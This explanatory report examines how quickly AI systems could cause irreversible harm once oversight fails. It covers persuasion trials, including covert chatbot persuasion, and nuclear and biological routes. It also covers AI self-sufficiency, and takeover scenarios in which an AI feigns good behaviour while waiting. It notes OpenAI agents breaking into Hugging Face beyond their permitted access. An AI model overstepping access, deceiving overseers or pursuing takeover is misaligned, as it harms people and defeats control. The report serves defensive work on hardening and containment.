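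AI systems could also get people to give away money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants got another chance to donate after about four and a half months, the researchers found no remaining effect.

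People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose the topic. They recruited 3,160 US voters to use a custom chatbot, which behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

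The secret campaign moved support in a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. It had a small effect, 0.034 standard deviations, on a more sensitive three-question scale. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved opinions about ten times as much on the same scale, and moved support in the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points.

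The main problem was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the message, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Those who did see it changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

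Secretly changing the views of a whole population therefore looks slow and risky, at least with methods like these. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company or AI system might achieve more.

Persuading a few officials or executives would be a different task, because someone who uses an AI system to prepare decisions brings up the subject themselves, reads long answers and comes back the next day. The effect also would not have to last for months if it led to a decision that was hard to reverse, such as giving the system access to a military network.

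But neither experiment tested this. Participants were persuaded to give away pennies and change their ratings of policies, which is probably much easier than persuading someone to betray an employer or ignore a security rule. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive system still has to reach its target, and that login and identity checks could keep it out.

### Weapons and machines that already exist

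Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a dangerous machine that needs no new industry. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined whether AI could use them to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild. But a nuclear war that fell short of extinction and destroyed most governments could still be irreversible in every way that matters to the people alive at the time.

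The speed of this route depends on the controls around the weapon. It could take minutes if a machine accepted commands over a network, or if the few people who could authorise the weapon's use believed false information. The route would be much harder if several people had to act separately, by hand, using information from different sources.

The same reasoning applies to armed drones, chemical plants and industrial robots, which are less destructive individually but much more common. Their number is also growing.

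Some plans that rely on existing industry would still be slow. Vermeer's team considered greenhouse gases that factories can already make and that are far more potent than carbon dioxide. Making the Earth uninhabitable would take a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, and someone would have to hide their production from international monitoring.

### What did 153 novices manage in a laboratory?

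Biological agents are especially concerning because, as Chan and colleagues note, a virus spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work first.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with such work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

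| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI group did not complete the central tasks more often, but it got further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more members of the AI group reached the step, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even made success less likely.

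So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Many participants also got less from the models than an expert might have. Four in ten never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

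The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about today's models, and even weaker evidence about superhuman ones. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

The participants also directed the work, and the AI responded only when asked. An AI system running its own project could hire trained technicians, watch their work through a camera and correct each mistake, or send instructions to an automated laboratory. On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion.

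AI seems to help novices much more with computer work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological computer tasks as novices with only the internet. That study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which also lists two earlier laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants.

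No newer model has yet had a comparable public test. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a small trial in which ten novices used its model Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

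A biological attack would be fastest if the attacker could rely on existing knowledge and experienced workers. Developing a biological agent with new properties would require slow experiments to check that it worked.

### Could a biological attack kill everyone?

In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system called Consensus-1 covers much of the land with factories and solar panels before it attacks humanity. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours, and sends drones after the survivors.

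In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if technology could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the world's second-best AI could also install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), and he gives a general range of 10 to 20. A disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would be about enough to stop it,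 but a tenfold reduction would not. The threefold estimate for warnings depends on tests that recognise an unfamiliar infection. Buterin hopes that constant genetic sequencing of environmental samples would reveal one.

Buterin does not expect people to come through such an attack unharmed, and calls an all-out biological war extremely dangerous. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI system that already had a powerful position to lose. His argument has three conditions:

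- Local authorities that the leading AI does not control run physical security.
- The leading AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, partly agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts that events would probably be less clean than in the story and can imagine "a messy war" instead. He says the writers were under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He still expects people to lose if the first superintelligence is deceptive and both its developer and the US government trust it.

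He also agrees that a friendly AI system could prepare defences against any particular method of attack, but he doubts that one would exist in time. He expects power to have become too concentrated by then, and he fears that a friendly system six months behind the leader would be too late. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag matters little if an AI takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

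Davidson's reply is more convincing for a robot army than for a pathogen, because a pathogen needs far less infrastructure. A six-month lead could matter a great deal in a biological attack if buildings did not yet have the defences installed.

Vermeer's team was more worried about pathogens than about nuclear weapons. It thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The hardest part of causing extinction would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, which would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

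Any such analysis covers only methods people have thought of. The commenter abramdemski argued against Buterin that a superintelligence would probably choose a better plan than any people could describe. The known obstacles therefore may not guarantee a minimum delay, although an unknown plan would still need some way to act on the physical world.

### Could people do the physical work?

An AI system without robots could have people do physical work for it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people can. He doubts people would accept it, and hopes they wouldn't.

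A smaller plan would not need everyone's consent. Many people already do physical work for clients they never meet, and an AI system with money could hire them through ordinary companies. Keeping the plan secret would be harder. Vermeer writes that to cause extinction, an AI system would need, among other things, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough.

Human labour can replace missing robots, but it doesn't make construction or experiments faster. Relying on human workers would be fast only for plans that need a modest amount of work with existing equipment.

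### When could AI systems do without people?

If every person died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop working, because nobody would repair the power stations. In a January 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines AI self-sufficiency as the point at which AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would need chips, electricity and robots, and would have to maintain the whole supply chain, including the mines. They would also have to solve new problems as materials ran out or the environment changed.

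Any AI system that wanted to survive would therefore have to reach this point before wiping out humanity. Published guesses about when that could happen differ by decades:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cotra | Possible within 5 years; more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance that it never happens |

According to a summary of her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI systems will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. They could then have human workers build robots for them. Within another year or two, AI systems might run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without human labour.

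These are personal judgements, not results from a model. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about three things:

- **Robot bodies.** Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good control. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially hands and durability. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days.
- **The last few tasks.** Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, in places as scattered as a Chilean mine and a crawl space under a house. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks.
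- **Unwritten knowledge.** If every chip worker disappeared, Lee says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The production estimates discussed earlier suggest a much faster expansion once robots can build robots, so the length of the delay depends largely on when that becomes possible. Cotra also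 allows for a route through tiny, partly biological machines, which might not need humanoid robots.

### Control without extinction

An AI system that still depends on people for electricity and repairs has a reason not to destroy them, but this protects people less than it might seem to. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers. Even 80 million people would be only about 1% of humanity, so an AI system might in principle survive a catastrophe that killed most of the others. In practice it would struggle to spare the particular workers it needs and everyone who supplies them with food, fuel and parts, especially if the catastrophe were a pandemic.

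An AI system that still depended on human labor would more likely take control and keep people working. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical tasks. People would be alive but unable to change course, which would already be an irreversible catastrophe. Computer attacks and political capture could bring this about without any new factories.

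The system could also wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system that had gained lasting control would be in no hurry and could carry out its plans much later. Before it gained control, it could behave well while companies built robots and automated chip factories for their own reasons, and people might mistake its waiting for good intentions. Cotra expects that AI companies and their suppliers would race to build these robots and factories, and doubts that regulation or slow adoption within the industry would delay them by more than a couple of years.

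Self-preservation would not restrain every attacker. People who use AI to make a weapon may not care whether AI systems survive, and an AI system might pursue a goal that doesn't require its own survival or misjudge how much it depends on people. The years AI systems would need to become self-sufficient therefore delay deliberate human extinction by a system that acts to preserve itself, but not a catastrophe caused by misuse or error.

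An AI that wants to survive has a reason to spare the people it depends on, but that protection would weaken before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra points out that once AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, willing or coerced helpers could be enough. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it still requires each year.

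## Can essential infrastructure be made safer within the delay?

Cyberattacks and biological attacks don't require robot factories, so AI systems, or people using them, could attempt them soon after oversight fails. The main defence against both is infrastructure hardening, which means making software, power, water, health and other essential systems harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. People can patch a server or filter the air in a school without following an AI system's reasoning, so hardening could still work when they no longer understand the most capable systems. But much of the work happens outside computers, where AI helps least.

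### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Chan and colleagues think defenders could keep pace more easily in computer security than in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine. They cite *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 RAND paper that describes such asymmetries. They add that the gap could widen if AI systems became capable in biology before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

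History gives some reason for calm. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* points out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable effect on the frequency or damage of biological attacks. But sequencing only reads DNA, and making a working virus is harder for an attacker. Attacks have also been rare partly because few people have tried.

In computer security, the balance depends partly on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models, growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The reason is that an attacker needs a flaw the defender has missed, and any fixed program has a limited number of flaws. As a simplified example, suppose a program has N flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The number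 that only the attacker knows is:

N × p × (1 − p)

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10% of them, the attacker can use the 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, and falls to about 1 when each finds 99%. If AI made both sides very good at finding flaws, defenders would win.

This calculation assumes that defenders remove every flaw they find. If only a share d of the fixes reaches the computers in use, the formula becomes N × p × (1 − p × d). An organisation that installs only half the fixes becomes less safe as both sides get better at finding flaws. When both sides find 99% of them, the attacker has about 50 flaws to use, twice the worst case in the first calculation.

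Many organisations are slow to secure their systems. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone argue that most such firms have escaped serious harm because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. AI would make these firms worth attacking too. It could also turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack much sooner, so a two-week policy that looks good today might be too slow.

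Past attacks show delays in both installing available fixes and detecting intrusions. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. In the same year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in its web software and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax didn't notice for another 76 days. Years before the breach, an internal audit had recommended automatic updates and a proper inventory of the company's systems.

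AI could have made that inventory and installed the missing update. But Equifax already knew what to do, and better tools don't help a company that fails to act on its own audit. Researchers also disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage in cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments for each side. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attackers have historically had large structural advantages.

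### Software: proofs, patches and old machines

Checking and fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. The projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws.

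That is only 6% of the reports, although a later count would include fixes that were still in progress in May. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Sending more reports doesn't necessarily help. In November, Anthropic (2026) lowered its total of reported flaws, mainly because many of its reports duplicated one another.

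A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain type. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof that covers every input within stated limits, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Verification used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used code by feeding it random inputs to make it crash.

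A model that makes mistakes can still write reliable proofs, because a small, separately verified program checks each one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that if the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People therefore don't have to trust the model's reasoning about the proof, but they do have to check that the statement it proved is the one they wanted. (Whether they could trust other defences that AI systems write is a harder question.)

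The proofs so far are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, each program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing its own internal checks. Most servers use other types of processor, and real applications may call a tested library in ways the test program doesn't. A program that never crashes can still send a patient's records to the wrong person, and a proof about its code doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

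Memory errors are among the flaws that attackers use most, so removing them from common libraries would meaningfully improve security. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting formal verification with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the outset how people will adopt the verified versions. It also recommends other measures that work on larger programs and take effect sooner.

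Vitalik Buterin is more optimistic about the long term. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that developers with good enough AI tools will find all the important bugs before they release their code. He expects some bugs to remain where people's intentions are complicated or where security hardly matters, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find a lot of bugs. That short term could fall in the period after people lose oversight, and it would last as long as the old software stayed in use.

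AI can already do much of the work of finding a software flaw, writing and testing a fix, and sometimes proving the fix correct. After that, a maintainer has to accept the fix, a supplier has to include it in a product, and each user has to install it. A hospital may have to wait for a night when it can restart the system safely. A factory controller may be so old that its maker no longer issues updates, so someone has to replace it. Well-run companies can complete these steps in days, but the slowest organisations can take years, even if AI makes the fix itself free.

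### Replacing the internet's cryptography

In December 2026, organisations learned that they would have to replace some of the cryptography protecting the internet sooner than they had planned. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error won't remove them. Both companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

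The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already acted on the findings, urging operators of the most sensitive government systems on 2 December to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Neither company named the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. These are the two most common families of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely online. Officials have not said that anyone has broken encryption now in use.

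Replacements exist because experts had spent years preparing for a different danger, a quantum computer large enough to break both RSA and elliptic-curve systems. The US standards agency NIST began a public search for alternatives in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these standards do not share the newly found weaknesses.

Several deadlines for the switch have moved closer:

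| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | New purchases | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, the critical ones first | First half of 2027, previously several years away |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | Remaining systems | 2030, previously 2035 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) is the source for the federal and Google dates. It also reports that the NSA instructs operators to list every place where they use public-key cryptography, update the systems that manage their keys, and decide what to do about equipment that cannot accept updates.

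AI could do most of the listing and much of the reprogramming. It can't upgrade a device whose keys are fixed in its hardware, so someone has to buy a replacement, install it and often have it certified. Both ends of a connection also have to support the same method, so a bank can't finish until its partners do. The security firm Keyfactor told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

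Earlier replacements took decades. In 2005 cryptographers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files. Researchers demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Far fewer people saw replacing SHA-1 as urgent, so the new migration should go faster. But the roughly six months that two well-funded AI companies have given themselves doesn't show how long a small water utility will need.

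Migrating to new cryptography also comes too late to protect some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new cryptography doesn't protect copies already taken.

The new standards may not last either. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate work that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards central to the US government's plans. The method does not break them in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto's article presented the NSA's advisory as a response to this work, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the new weaknesses were unrelated to it.

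If AI systems keep finding such weaknesses, organisations will have to change their cryptography more than once. An organisation that needs four years each time could spend the whole delay catching up. Specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything else.

The episode is encouraging in one respect, because the companies found the weaknesses through their own testing and defenders heard about them before the public had access to the models. Defenders get that early warning only if whoever finds a weakness is willing to tell them. An AI system that escaped oversight, or a less scrupulous developer, could find a similar weakness and use it secretly.

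### Biological defences

Defenders can try to stop an attacker from making a pathogen, keep it from spreading, or protect the people it reaches. In each case, AI helps with the design work but much less with the rest of the work.

| Measure | What AI could speed up | What would stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Comparing sequences and checking customers | Getting every supplier and country to take part |
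| Cleaning indoor air | Designing lamps and planning installation | Making the equipment and fitting it room by room |
| Protective equipment | Planning production and deliveries | Making, storing and fitting the masks |
| Vaccines | Designing the vaccine and possibly shortening trials | Making the doses and giving them to people |

Screening DNA orders is probably the cheapest measure. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Free screening software already exists. Members of the main industry group, which has about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, have agreed to screen, but an attacker could look for a supplier outside the group or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. In the United States, a 2024 policy required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen,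 but a presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing software missed many of them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. AI could make such updates quickly. Because a few companies sell most custom DNA, the updates would take effect sooner than a security fix that millions of computer owners have to install. But screening gives no protection once a pathogen exists.

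Air filters and germicidal lamps work against most airborne diseases, even before anyone has identified the pathogen. A household fan with four furnace filters taped to it costs around $100 and can clean the air of a 500-square-foot room about eight times an hour. Equipping the roughly 97 billion square feet of commercial floor space in the United States would take nearly 200 million of these units and cost about $19 billion, not counting electricity, replacement filters or people's homes. A rich country could afford that, but producing 200 million fans and 800 million filters quickly would be much harder unless buyers had started years earlier.

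Far-UVC lamps, which emit short-wavelength ultraviolet light that barely penetrates human skin, could do more with less equipment. In a 2022 experiment, they reduced living bacteria in the air of a room-sized chamber by over 98%. The experiment didn't measure how many infections the lamps would prevent in a busy office, where people also infect one another at close range. Buterin's estimate that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold is plausible, but only in buildings that have the equipment.

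Masks would protect individuals in the meantime. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, warn that progress in biology may make pathogens easier to engineer, and examine physical defences. A reusable rubber respirator costs about $30 and lasts for years, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost around $1.5 billion. The main difficulty is having enough respirators ready before an attack. 3M, one of the largest makers, roughly tripled its output of disposable respirators in 2020, to about 2 billion, but hospitals still ran short. Stockpiled respirators could let workers keep power, water and food supplies running while scientists developed a vaccine.

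Vaccines are the clearest example of the asymmetry. In War on the Rocks (2026), a researcher whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine argues that an attacker might need only weeks to create and release an engineered pathogen, while conventional defences against it can take years. The estimate of weeks looks too short for most attackers, since few novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the central steps, with or without AI. It is more plausible for an experienced team, or for an AI system directing one. The researcher also asks Congress to restore funding for mRNA research, the researcher's own field.

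CEPI, an international vaccine fund, aims to have vaccines ready for emergency use within 100 days of scientists recognising a new threat. Even if AI shortened that time, people would still have to make and inject the doses. A year after regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, about half of the world's population had completed a first course. In the poorest countries, fewer than one person in ten had received even one dose.

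Equipment already in place is worth more against a fast attack than a better vaccine that arrives later. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends steering research so that protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones. But usable air cleaners and respirators are already on sale, so research is not the main gap for them.

### Running power and water by hand

To prepare for attacks they fail to stop, utilities can keep a way to run essential equipment without computers. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment operators used to control the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working.

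Manual operation has also worked as a backup for water systems. In November 2023, staff switched to it after hackers disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.

A utility can prepare for manual operation without new technology. It has to keep hand-operated valves and switches, employ enough people who know how to use them, and practise. It could do much of this within a year, and its own staff could check that it worked. But utilities are saving money by replacing workers' visits with remote controls, which leaves fewer people who could run a plant by hand. If companies automate faster as AI improves, utilities could lose some of their ability to run by hand when people most need it.

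It also fails if an attack destroys the equipment. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid out of step. A utility that loses machines this way needs spares. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, are the hardest to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, makers build many of them to order, and buyers currently wait two to four years.

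US utilities have shared spare transformers since 2006. In 2015 Congress asked the Department of Energy to plan a national reserve, but the department recommended relying mainly on the industry's own arrangements. AI could help design transformers that fit more sites, so that each spare could be used at any of them. Someone would still have to buy the spares years ahead, in competition with the companies building power supplies for data centres and robot factories, so the shortage that delays AI's physical expansion also delays this defence.

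Water utilities depend less on huge custom machines, and they can keep spare pumps, generator fuel and treatment chemicals on site. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a few employees, and that is too many for any central authority to prepare.

### Do people build defences before the harm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they do. In the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo opened about Buterin's essay, he addressed people who hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. Some chatbot users had developed delusions, and Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that even after a first disaster, governments often fail to act. COVID-19 did not lead them to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. (The US government had ordered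 a pause in federal funding for the riskiest of this work two months before he wrote, but that was five years after the pandemic began.)

Plenty of evidence supports him. Murphy and Stone find that companies tend to raise security spending sharply after a successful attack, not before. Public bodies can be just as slow. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Several states and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October, a month before the attack in Aliquippa.

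Another objection, from Kokotajlo, is that some dangers are too varied to defend against in advance. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence may be a similar case, where the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AI systems have good aims.

But people have sometimes acted in time. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although nobody had used smallpox in an attack. Fuzzing, which tests software with random inputs, is a partial example. Anthropic recalls that when developers first used it on a large scale, some people feared it would help attackers. It did,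 but projects such as OSS-Fuzz then made it a standard way to protect software.

The effort to fix the year-2000 computer bug had unusual advantages. People knew what would fail and when, and each company would pay for its own failures. A catastrophe caused by AI has no known date, and a water utility would bear only a small part of the losses.

Post-quantum cryptography is the best example of preparing a defense without a fixed deadline. Cryptographers developed and tested the standards before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old systems, and those standards now protect against a threat from AI that hardly anyone had planned for. Filters, respirators and hand-operated valves could be useful in the same way, since they work against many attacks that nobody has described in advance. Installing the new cryptography has gone less well. More than two years after NIST published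 the standards, the NSA still had to ask operators to hurry, and its most urgent advice was to find out where they were using the old cryptography.

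## Can AI systems still be contained once people cannot follow their reasoning?

Hardening protects the possible targets of an attack, but there are far too many to protect at once. Containment limits where an AI system can run and what it can reach, and it keeps people able to stop the system. Most of this work falls to a small number of AI companies and data centres instead of 50,000 water systems.

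People might also be able to contain AI systems whose reasoning they can no longer follow. A model runs on particular chips in particular buildings, uses electricity that a meter can measure, and needs a network connection or a person to affect anything outside. Inspectors can count chips and trace cables without following the model's reasoning. In Luuk's terms, containment restricts a system's control, and intelligence without control has little effect.

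Physical barriers are more dependable here than software ones. Leaving out a network cable removes a connection that an AI system could exploit. A firewall, by contrast, is a program, and a system that finds software flaws better than its owners do might find one in it. Encryption has a similar weakness if AI systems keep discovering problems in the mathematics behind it.

### Isolated data centres and protected weights

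Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to run some tests and deployments of automated AI researchers on air-gapped networks. These have no outside connection, so people have to carry data in and out. The separation has to work in practice. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though they were not supposed to have internet access.

Isolation wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, because the chips, code, data and experiments needed for the research loop could all be inside an isolated facility. But a company that isolated its research systems couldn't sell access to them over the internet or connect them directly to an outside laboratory.

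The model's weights must also stay inside the building. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model, even after the original is switched off.

A deliberately slow outgoing connection would give staff time to notice a theft of a model's weights, even if they understood nothing about the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it out would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second.

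This works for a research site that sends out very little, but not for a company that serves the public. If OpenAI used all its computing power to generate 10 trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, its models would produce 40 terabytes of text a day, which is 40 times the size of the model in the example.

Research secrets are even harder to contain. A better training method might fit in a few pages, or an employee might remember it and take it to a new job. If software improvements account for most of the recent progress, a competitor with plenty of chips might gain more from the method than from one set of weights.

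### Who could order a halt?

Chan and colleagues also want closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures agreed with their operators for pausing specific research workloads. A data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as AI researchers, so cutting power to the whole site would harm people unconnected to the research. Pausing only the research would leave the models that customers already use running. To do this, the operator would need reliable records of which chips were running which job, kept somewhere the AI system couldn't alter them.

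Someone outside the company also has to know when to act. Because companies use their newest systems internally first, they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could evaluate systems before internal use, or work inside AI companies. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping resident inspectors at power plants.

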